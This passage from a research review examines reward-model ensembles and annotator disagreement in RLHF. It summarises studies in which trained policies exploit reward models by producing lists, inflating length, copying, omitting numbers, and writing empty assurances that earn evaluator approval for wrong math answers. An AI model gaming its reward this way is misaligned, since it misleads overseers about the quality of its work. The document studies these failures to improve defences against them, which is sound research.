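Suppose one rater pool wants short answers, another wants detailed ones, and both want the truth. Neither pool's reward model has learned to detect invented sources. The numbers are made up:

| Response | Model 1 (short) | Model 2 (detailed) | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Detailed and accurate | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
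| Medium length, invented sources | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both annotator pools would reject the third response if they checked it, but averaging the reward models' scores ties it with the two accurate responses, and taking the minimum or penalizing variance ranks it first. The models agree on its score because both pools overlook the same problem, while their scores for the accurate responses differ because the pools have different preferences.

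Training reward models on annotators with different aims can still block an exploit by accident. A model trained on people who dislike long answers would give a low score to the padded answer about Seattle's airport. But it would also give a low score to a long answer that other people find useful, and it wouldn't protect against exploits unrelated to length.

### How much error an average removes

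The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. Let $s$ be the variance of each member's error, $\rho$ the correlation between two members' errors and $K$ the number of members. The variance of the average error adds up $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances and divides by $K^2$:

$$\frac{Ks + K(K-1)\rho s}{K^2} = s\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With five members and $s = 1$, the variance of the ensemble's average error is 0.20 if the members' errors are independent and 0.84 if their correlation is 0.8. In the second case, even 100 members only reduce the variance to 0.802, because averaging doesn't reduce the $s\rho$ term.

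Training each member on labels from different annotators could lower the correlation, but each member then has less data and makes larger errors. If the correlation falls to 0.5 while $s$ rises to 1.5, the variance of the average is $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.90$, which is higher than 0.84. In this example, splitting the data reduces the variance of the average only if it raises each member's error variance by less than 40%.

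Training each member on separate data may not reduce the ensemble's error, because each member then has less data. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, made up of three independent parts, with 0.6 from the shared base, 0.2 from the limited training data and 0.2 from the randomness of training. If five members learn from the same data, they share the first two parts, so their average has an error variance of $0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2/5 = 0.84$. If each member instead gets a separate fifth of the data, and the data part is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, that part rises to 1.0 in each member but becomes independent across members. The average then has the same error variance as before, $0.6 + 1.0/5 + 0.2/5 = 0.84$.

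The expected variance of the five scores around their mean does change, rising from 0.16 to 0.96, so a disagreement penalty has a much stronger signal where the data are thin. The same holds for bad habits that differ between pools. If hurried annotators in one pool favor long answers and those in another favor short ones, a model trained on everyone roughly averages the two habits, and so does the mean of two separate models. Separate training makes the conflict visible, but it can't reveal a habit that every pool shares, and it doesn't change the 0.6 from the base.

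### Resampling the data for one base

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether training ensemble members on different data makes their disagreement informative. They fine-tuned each member from the same pretrained language model on human comparisons of summaries. For each member, a coin flip decided whether each comparison counted double or not at all, so each member learned from a random half of the data and any two members shared about half of their comparisons.

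They first used the ensemble for active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people label next. From every 16 candidate comparisons, they selected the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, until they had 4,096 labels. Training on these labels was not significantly better than training on randomly chosen ones, although it should have been if disagreement marks what a model hasn't learned.

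To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and used its predictions to generate labels for new ensembles. This gave every member the same known target, so they could measure each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore predicted error better than chance, but accounted for at most about 13% of the variation.

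Resampling the data raised the correlation slightly compared with giving every ensemble member the same data, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Gleave and Irving suspected that members fine-tuned from one language model stay too similar, and suggested pretraining several models. They did not test this explanation by changing the base model, and they tested only summarization, where random selection may be hard to beat.

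### Changing the base instead

Eisenstein and colleagues made that change the following year. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the training sample of web text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a news article.

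The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out examples. At the largest size, their accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point on every task. They diverged once a policy or a search selected for high scores.

In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries. It scored its choices at 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed scored the same choices at 2.63 on average, and models with different pretraining scored them at 2.35. The apparent gain was therefore about 11% smaller when measured by models with a different fine-tuning seed, and about 24% smaller when measured by models with a different pretraining seed. Two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining.

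The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretrained model, while each member of a pretraining ensemble has its own. For each prompt, the researchers picked the response with the highest mean score from 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for the assistant. The table shows how often that response beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model.

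| Reward model | Reddit summaries, 220M | Reddit summaries, 770M | Reddit summaries, 3B | Assistant, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 81.6% |

On Reddit summaries, the fine-tuning ensemble improved on a single model, and changing the pretraining seed added at least as much again. This further gain was smaller for the assistant. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models did about as well on summaries as a single 3-billion-parameter model. The combining rule mattered little, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

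The contrast was sharper in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the assistant's score on the larger reward model from 1.03 to −0.35 when a single model supplied the reward, from 1.50 to 0.04 when a fine-tuning ensemble did, and from 1.75 to 1.22 when a pretraining ensemble did. So the pretraining ensemble limited reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

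The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also had a language model, PaLM 2, judge the responses. PaLM 2 also favored ensembles over single models, but its judgments revealed more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning. By these judgments, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly in choosing assistant responses. On news summaries, where the reward was factual consistency, both kinds of ensemble brought only small improvements.

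### The exploits that survived

By inspecting the trained policies, Eisenstein and colleagues found five exploits that even the pretraining ensembles didn't stop:

- The assistant turned about half of its answers into lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- The longest passage copied from the original post also doubled in length.
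- News summaries became very short.
- News summaries left out numbers, which made them less specific and harder to get wrong.

They attribute all five to errors that the members share. Not all members shared the error for lists, since lists rose to about half of the answers for only three of the five when each trained a policy alone. Those three were enough to make the ensemble's mean reward lists too. For the news summaries, policies trained against each of the five members showed the same shift.

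The preference data help explain some of these exploits. The summaries annotators chose were slightly longer and copied slightly more, so the reward models learned a real tendency that training then exaggerated. A reward model trained on annotators who dislike length or copying could plausibly be less prone to these exploits. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels don't clearly explain why the models favored them, and labels from new annotators might not remove that bias.

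All the reward models for a given task learned from the same labels, so these experiments can't show what difference separate annotators would have made. Eisenstein and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset. One provided the reward for training a policy, and the other scored the same policy. Both scores rose during training, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Separate data produced some different mistakes, though the two models shared pretraining data and may also have made some of the same ones.

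### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what an ensemble's disagreement can and can't measure. Write member $j$'s error as $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all members and $u_j$ is its own, and assume that these parts are independent. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{spread}] = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

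where the spread is the variance of the members' scores for one response. The common error $c$ appears only in the first expression. An ensemble can therefore show little disagreement while its mean is badly wrong, or a lot of disagreement while its mean is nearly right.

No analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that every ensemble member shares. If every member gives a response a 4, the scores are the same whether it deserves a 4 or a 1. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a verified answer, or further assumptions.

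When ensemble members learn from different people, the spread reflects differences in those people's values as well as $u_j$, so even a wide spread doesn't show that the members make different mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much a search can exploit what averaging leaves behind. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and apart from any offset common to all responses, the winner among $n$ responses is overrated on average by at most

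$$\sqrt{2v \ln n}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the mean error. With 64 responses, this limit is 2.88 points for a single model with $v = 1$, 2.64 for the five correlated members with $v = 0.84$, and 1.29 for five independent members with $v = 0.2$. The correlated ensemble loses its advantage once the search grows from 64 to about 140 responses.

To see how correlated real evaluators are, the researchers measured a panel of four learned models against a fifth, held out as the standard. The panel's mean was about as reliable as that of 1.5 independent evaluators, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 if all four models have the same error variance. This figure is rough because random noise in the held-out model looks like an error shared by the whole panel, which makes the panel seem less diverse than it is. Mistakes that the held-out model shares with the panel make it seem more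 diverse.

A second test used school mathematics problems, for which the correct answers are known. Five evaluators together selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than one evaluator did on average, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. Averaging their scores also made the selected solution's score much less overstated. None of the more elaborate rules for combining scores clearly beat the mean. The test had only 120 problems, and the small model that wrote the solutions rarely got one right, so the comparison between rules is weak.

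### A guarantee for averaging, and its conditions

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a more encouraging result. The expected gap in true reward between the best policy for the mean of $K$ reward models, under a KL penalty, and the best policy for the true reward shrinks at a rate of $K^{-1/2}$. Using four times as many reward models should therefore roughly halve the gap.

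The proof assumes that the members are drawn independently from a distribution of reward models whose average is exactly the true reward. This means that $\rho = 0$ in the formula for the average error. If every member inherits the same error from its base, the ensemble's mean converges to the true reward plus that error, and adding members only makes the mean vary less around that wrong value. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work.

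Random samples of annotators could satisfy part of the assumption. If the "true reward" means the average of everyone's preferences, differences between randomly chosen people cancel out as the sample grows. But this treats the average as right for everyone, and it doesn't reduce errors that come from the base model.

### Four different language models with the same weakness

Changing the random seed varies the base model only slightly. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) varied it more by using evaluators from four model families. Rentschler and Roberts trained a small Qwen model to solve school mathematics problems without showing it the answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

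Training the model on its own judgments raised accuracy from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching training with the correct answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions by writing empty assurances that its conclusion was the only logical one, or by repeating the final answer many times.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from the model itself and three others, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but the late collapse still happened. The policy found wording that most of the evaluators accepted. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse, and giving it on 10% kept accuracy stable.

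These evaluators were prompted language models that no annotator group had trained for the task, and one of them was the policy itself, which kept changing during training. The researchers tested only the average score. Using the minimum might have delayed the collapse if even one evaluator had kept giving the empty assurances low scores. Still, four separately developed models shared a weakness that optimization could exploit, and adding a few facts from outside the ensemble did more to prevent the collapse than adding three more evaluators.

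### The nearest test with different people

In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing an ensemble built from different annotators. They wanted to learn from users' preferences without collecting their data. In federated learning, each user's device, called a client, trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the updated model to a central server, which averages the copies.

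Wu and colleagues train a selector instead of a reward model. The selector is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Their simpler method, FedBis, trains one selector on all the clients. Their ensemble method, FedBiscuit, trains three or five selectors and groups the clients by their choices, much as MaxMin-RLHF groups annotators. It adds two steps. It first trains each selector on randomly sampled clients, so that the selectors start out slightly different. Later, whenever a cluster is too large, the server moves some of its clients to their next-best selector, so that cluster sizes differ by at most one client.

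The selectors then vote on new pairs of responses, and the majority's choices become the DPO training data for a policy. All the selectors share a base model and differ only in small sets of added weights, so the setup varies the annotators but not the base model.

For summarization, the clients were 53 real annotators who had each made between 1 and 12,985 comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The table shows how often an automated judge preferred the trained policy's summary to one written by a person.

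| Selector's base | Policy | One selector | Three selectors | Five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5B | Gemma, 2B | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen-2, 0.5B | Llama 2, 7B | 89.6% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemma, 2B | Gemma, 2B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemma, 2B | Llama 2, 7B | 86.2% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Gemma, 2B | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 7B | 91.9% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

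A single selector did best in four of the six rows, and five selectors did worse than three in every row. Wu and colleagues suggest that clustering helped little here because these annotators met regularly to agree on standards. Another possible reason is that each selector in the larger ensembles got less training. Every version had 500 rounds with five clients each, or 2,500 client updates in total, which is about 830 updates per selector with three selectors and 500 with five. Using more selectors may have made their mistakes more varied, but the reduced training probably also made each selector's mistakes larger.

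The second task was answering questions, with preferences inferred from Reddit votes. Three selectors did better than a single selector in three of the six comparisons, and five selectors did better in four. Most of the differences were about the size of the reported uncertainty. Wu and colleagues also created the 200 clients artificially by dividing the data unevenly by topic, so a cluster could represent an interest in cooking or physics instead of a preference for certain kinds of answers.

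FedBiscuit differs from FedBis both in having several selectors and in grouping similar clients, so even a clear win for FedBiscuit could have come from either change. Separating the two effects would take a third version with the same number of selectors but randomly assigned clients. Wu and colleagues did not include one, although the first stage of their method already trains selectors this way. They also reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which would hide a late decline from reward hacking. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether clustering by preference made the selectors harder to exploit.

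### Does the base outweigh the annotators?

If reward models' opinions come mostly from pretraining, training them on different annotators may change little. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) measured how closely the opinions of seven publicly available reward models match those of 60 demographic groups, using 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with each group's actual answers.

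The overall match depended mainly on the model, but the models ranked the groups in a similar order. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.30 among ethnic groups. On average, the models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. In separate tests for stereotypes, the seven models showed different biases.

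Part of the agreement may come from the measure. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally produces nearly even percentages, which will be closest to those of groups whose members are divided. Several such models would rank the groups similarly even if they favored different answers.

None of the seven models was trained on judgments from a chosen demographic group, so the study can't separate the influence of the base model from that of the annotators. Elle also tried describing the target group in the prompt and found no evidence that this overcame the models' biases. Training on a group's judgments is a more promising way to make a reward model represent that group. Dong and colleagues' separate reward model for a dissenting simulated user shows that enough consistent data can change what a model rewards.

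That success concerned choices similar to those in the training data. The exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found lie far outside such data, where each model has to extrapolate and members with a similar base model may extrapolate alike. Using different annotators could also change how the models extrapolate, but none of these studies compares reward models trained on different annotators with ones trained on random splits of the same size. A fair comparison would keep the base model, the number of members and the combining rule the same. It would also need to count mistakes only on responses that all the annotator groups judge alike, such as a wrong answer to a sum, because otherwise a difference in what people want would look like a difference in error.

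## How much disagreement between annotators reflects their values?

Choices alone don't show whether two rater pools differ in their values, how tired they were, or how they understood the question. Researchers have looked for the cause by reading the contested responses, asking the same person the same question twice, and changing the form of the question.

### Why two people choose differently

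Some of the disagreement in any labelling task comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and errors, as Kraus and Kroll (2025) note in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. They add that long or complex tasks cause more errors because people tire. The rest of the disagreement comes from annotators' experiences and beliefs.

The table lists the main sources of disagreement between annotators. The last three columns show whether the disagreement would remain if the same people judged again, if they had clearer instructions, or if they had the correct facts.

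| Source | Example | Judging again | Clearer instructions | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator means to pick A and clicks on B | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Fatigue | After hours of work, an annotator picks the longer response without reading either | Disappears if the annotator is rested | Remains | Remains |
| Unclear task | One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean comforting | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
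| Factual mistake | An annotator picks a response that recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers, for a problem it doesn't solve | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Taste | One person wants 53 words on whether gold or silver makes a better gift, another wants 356 | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Moral or political values | People differ on whether a chatbot should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government | Remains | Remains | Remains |

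Only differences in taste and in moral or political values remain after all three changes. However, instructions can remove a disagreement without changing what anyone wants. If a developer tells annotators to choose the shorter response, they will mostly agree, but those who wanted more detail will still want it. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a university team that wrote very detailed rules for classifying violence on television. The coders agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

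*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) statistically divides the variation in labels into item difficulty, each annotator's general tendency, how similarly the labeller and the person checking the label interpret the task, and noise from the occasion. All four appeared in its data. It recommends modelling annotators individually when differences between them dominate, which is a useful test to apply before training separate reward models. But a strong general tendency could just as easily reflect a habit of giving low ratings as an annotator's values.

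### What people disagree about in chatbot responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined every annotator's answers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two of the datasets that Halpern and colleagues used. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides were rarer, at 11% and 15% respectively.

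To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then independently labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to about 160%.

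| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
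| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one unclear request, the user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's qualities in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. Both are reasonable readings, and a clearer request would probably have shown which one the user meant.

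Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Safety accounted for a noticeable share of the disagreements in MultiPref and none in the HelpSteer2 sample, so how much disagreement involves moral questions depends on the dataset's prompts. With samples of 50 to 100 pairs, a figure near 40% has a standard error of five to seven percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their evidence only partly supports this, because they inferred each cause from the two responses without asking the annotators for their reasons. Two chatbot responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a disagreement caused by a random click can still be attributed to length. Their taxonomy of causes has no category for careless annotators, and its "errors" are mistakes in the responses.

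That last category also combines annotators' factual mistakes with differences in their priorities. One annotator may have missed an invented fact that another noticed, or both may have noticed it but one minded it less than the dull style of the other response.

### Reward models don't flag contested pairs

If a reward model gave nearly equal scores to two responses whenever people disagreed about them, a small score gap would signal disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair that people agreed on. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the gap distinguishes the two kinds of pair no better than chance.

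The six ordinary reward models trained for the study scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger public models scored 0.49 and 0.40. The 0.40 was for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, which had a larger gap between its rewards for the two responses on the contested pair than on the agreed pair about 60% of the time. Ordinary reward models therefore score contested pairs about as decisively as agreed ones.

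Bradley-Terry training can in principle represent a split vote as a small difference between the two responses' rewards, but training on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's did not help in these experiments. Distributional reward models did better, reaching at most 0.65.

The problem also affects language models used as judges. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed pairs. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often in contested pairs (57%) than in agreed ones (65%). When annotators disagreed over whether complying with a potentially harmful request was better than refusing it, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Labels from such a judge would mark one side of a moral disagreement as the better answer.

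An ensemble trained on pooled labels may have the same weakness, so a developer who wants to find contested pairs needs the individual votes.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

The votes still don't show which disagreements would last, and the most direct way to find out is to ask the same person the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about their users, includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to one of their own earlier ChatGPT queries, one that used personal information about them and one that didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their first choices.

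The annotators preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 preferences that were strong the first time (74%) and 17 of the 29 that were slight (59%).

These figures are rough. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points if all 75 comparisons are independent, and the error could be larger because the comparisons come from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the remaining 32% may have moved to a tie instead of changing sides. The researchers selected pairs in which personal information made a substantial difference, so ordinary comparisons may be more or less stable.

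Still, 68% falls within the range of 60 to 75% that Coste and colleagues gave for agreement between different annotators. If people agree with themselves no more often than with each other, little of their disagreement is stable. The share that persists follows from the identity that Saravanan and colleagues proved. It is the gap between the two disagreement rates, divided by the rate for different annotators:

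$$\frac{D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{diff}}}$$

Suppose two annotators disagree on 40% of pairs. If each contradicts themselves 32% of the time, only a fifth of the disagreement is persistent, compared with three quarters if they contradict themselves 10% of the time. A developer would have to measure both rates on the same comparisons, since the 68% self-agreement and the 60 to 75% agreement between annotators come from different tasks.

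Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used far more data but a less direct test. They searched two existing datasets, PRISM (the chatbot ratings that Raj also used) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful prompts are), for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. Both datasets use 100-point scales, and the researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%) in PRISM and 240 out of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

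Both counts probably overstate how unstable people are. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, only 65 involved the same response, and only 44 of those came from the same model. Someone who gives 80 to a good answer and 50 to a poor answer to the same question is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, but this figure appears to come from a much larger set of pairs matched only by prompt, which has the same problem.

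The PluriHarms ratings came from seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so a gap in the ratings was to be expected. For example, a question about the personal details a school keeps on its students scored 23 points higher on average than one about how the school records grades. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, about 29% of the gaps exceeded 15 points, and 17% exceeded 30.

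Whether two prompts are equivalent is itself a judgment, and one researcher made it. Two prompts judged equivalent asked, in different words, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated them 100 and 0, which is hard to defend as a considered view. But their average ratings also differed by 15 points, so many annotators may have found one wording more alarming.

The 44 exact repeats are the clearest cases of instability. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", a survey-research term for answers people give without having an opinion, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One person gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both an 87 and a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and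 evasive the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations, and because they selected cases with large gaps, the 44 can't show how often exact repeats produce such gaps.

Unstable answers may not average out across annotators. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

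However, this analysis measured inconsistency by how widely a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, compared with their ratings overall. An annotator who carefully distinguishes a question about the history of weapons from a request to build one would also give widely varying ratings. Removing such annotators could therefore remove a more permissive view of harm along with careless ratings, and a reward model trained on the remaining annotators would score responses as if everyone held the stricter view.

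Showing annotators exactly the same items again avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would cost $250, and they suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats, an annotator's rate of self-agreement has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This is small enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but too large to rank the other annotators.

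### Changes in an annotator's state

An annotator who is exhausted both times they label a comparison may make the same poor choice twice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material could change what annotators reward, for example by leading them to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort over those that move on to practical help.

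If each person's state varied independently around their usual judgment, the effects would cancel out over many labels. A shift in one direction that lasts, or that many annotators share, does not cancel. Let $p_0$ be the share of annotators who would normally prefer a response, $f$ the fraction of judgments made in the altered state, and $\delta$ the change in preference that the state causes. The share in the data is then

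$$p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of the judgments shift by 15 percentage points toward one response, the share favoring it rises from 50% to 53%, however many labels the developer collects. A Bradley-Terry model that fits this share exactly gives the favored response a reward 0.12 higher than the other's. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, optimization multiplies the favored response's odds relative to the other by about 3.3. If the shift affects a whole class of prompts, such as those from people in distress, it could noticeably change how the policy responds to them.

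Shared conditions also make a large pool of annotators less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200. If judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the pool provides about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

The numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such shifts in preference annotation. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation, where workers view violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead offer predictions that a company with the right records could test. The preference for comforting replies should grow with an annotator's exposure to distressing material. Choices should drift within a session, and annotators who share working conditions should change at the same time. If choices stay stable once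 the analysis accounts for topics, model versions and changes in instructions, the hypothesis loses support.

The possibility that working conditions affect annotators' answers matters particularly for ensembles built from separate pools. If one pool works long shifts on disturbing prompts and another works short shifts on ordinary ones, their reward models could differ for as long as those conditions last, even if both pools have the same values. Repeating questions under the same conditions would reproduce the disagreement and make it look like a difference in values. A better test would repeat some questions after a rest or a change of assignment.

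### When both responses are acceptable

The form of the question can also create apparent disagreement. If annotators have to choose between two answers, two people who would be content with either may pick different ones, and the dataset will record this as a disagreement.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let annotators accept as many responses as they liked instead of forcing them to choose between them. The 20 Malaysian participants saw three chatbot responses to each prompt, on subjects such as religion, language and work, and three people judged whether each response was acceptable. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed, but a person could reasonably accept both.

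In 225 of 321 judgments (70%), participants accepted more than one response. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support. Keeping only the most accepted response for each prompt discards other responses that participants also accepted. For example, the third response was the most accepted on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

Two or more responses had majority support for 79% of prompts. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, the figure would still have been about 80%. The 79% therefore shows only that participants were easy to satisfy. They probably weren't answering at random, because they gave a written reason for each rating and the published examples are sensible.

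That is enough to make forced choices hard to interpret, since many would be between two acceptable responses. The amount of false conflict this creates is unknown, because no participants in the study were forced to choose. Accepting two responses also doesn't make a person indifferent between them, since someone may accept a long answer and still prefer a short one every time.

Forcing annotators to choose between responses can't explain all the disagreement in preference data. MultiPref's annotators could declare a tie, and 39% of pairs were still contested. Indifference is unlikely to explain the disagreement on the 11% of pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

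### Noise to remove or signal to keep?

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each item has a correct label, which individual annotators sometimes miss. They take a majority vote, have annotators discuss an item until they agree, or drop items with too much disagreement. Their best argument is that independent mistakes cancel out when many people judge the same item. The repeat study strengthens this argument, because if people would not repeat many of their slight preferences, then keeping every dissenting vote keeps many accidental ones, and a reward model trained on one person's votes would learn those accidents as preferences.

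Researchers who treat disagreement as signal reply that some questions have no correct label. Kraus and Kroll imagine a classifier that must decide whether the sentence "The pure misery in these men's eyes is heartbreaking. Bless them!" is religious opinion or fact. They expect people's answers to depend partly on where they live and who they are. A majority vote on such a question treats the larger group's view as correct rather than removing an error, and it may overrule the same people each time.

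*Labels have Human Values* (2026) offers evidence that disagreement between annotators reflects their values. It groups annotations by the values that seem to lie behind them and measures how far disagreement about an item falls. In two sets of judgments about duties and rights, grouping by a standard list of human values removed nearly all the disagreement. In DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, disagreement fell further as the groups took more social and cultural characteristics into account. But part of any such fall is automatic, because smaller groups contain less disagreement by chance, and a group of one contains none. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much the values themselves explain.

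Kraus and Kroll argue that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. If annotators count how often a name appears in a document, one answer is correct and any disagreement is noise. Labelling images mostly means following guidelines, but some images are ambiguous. Identifying sexist or political language draws on people's own beliefs, so disagreement there is largely signal. They add that annotators also make slips and misunderstand these tasks, so treating every label as equally valid is also a mistake.

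Comparisons of chatbot responses are hard to place on this scale because a single pair can involve several kinds of judgment. One response may be short but contain a wrong date, while the other is accurate but long-winded. Annotators can check the date, but there is no correct answer to how much brevity is worth.

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check that answers express preferences before combining them. One objection is that a more flexible statistical model of noise could absorb the unstable answers. They respond that the treatment should depend on the reason for the answer. A developer should discard an answer from someone with no opinion, rewrite a question that people misread, and keep a real difference in values. Another objection is that most inconsistency is inattention, but they report that it persists among annotators who pass attention checks. They leave open whether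 filtering or reweighting answers on this basis would produce a better reward model.

Zhang and colleagues show that contested pairs usually contain something people could reasonably disagree about, and Ghafouri and colleagues show that some individual ratings are close to arbitrary. These findings are compatible, because people can be inconsistent when rating replies to a greeting and still have stable views on whether a chatbot should refuse a request. Neither study measures what share of disagreement in a preference dataset comes from values, and that share would vary with the prompts and the annotators' working conditions.

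### Stability is necessary but not sufficient

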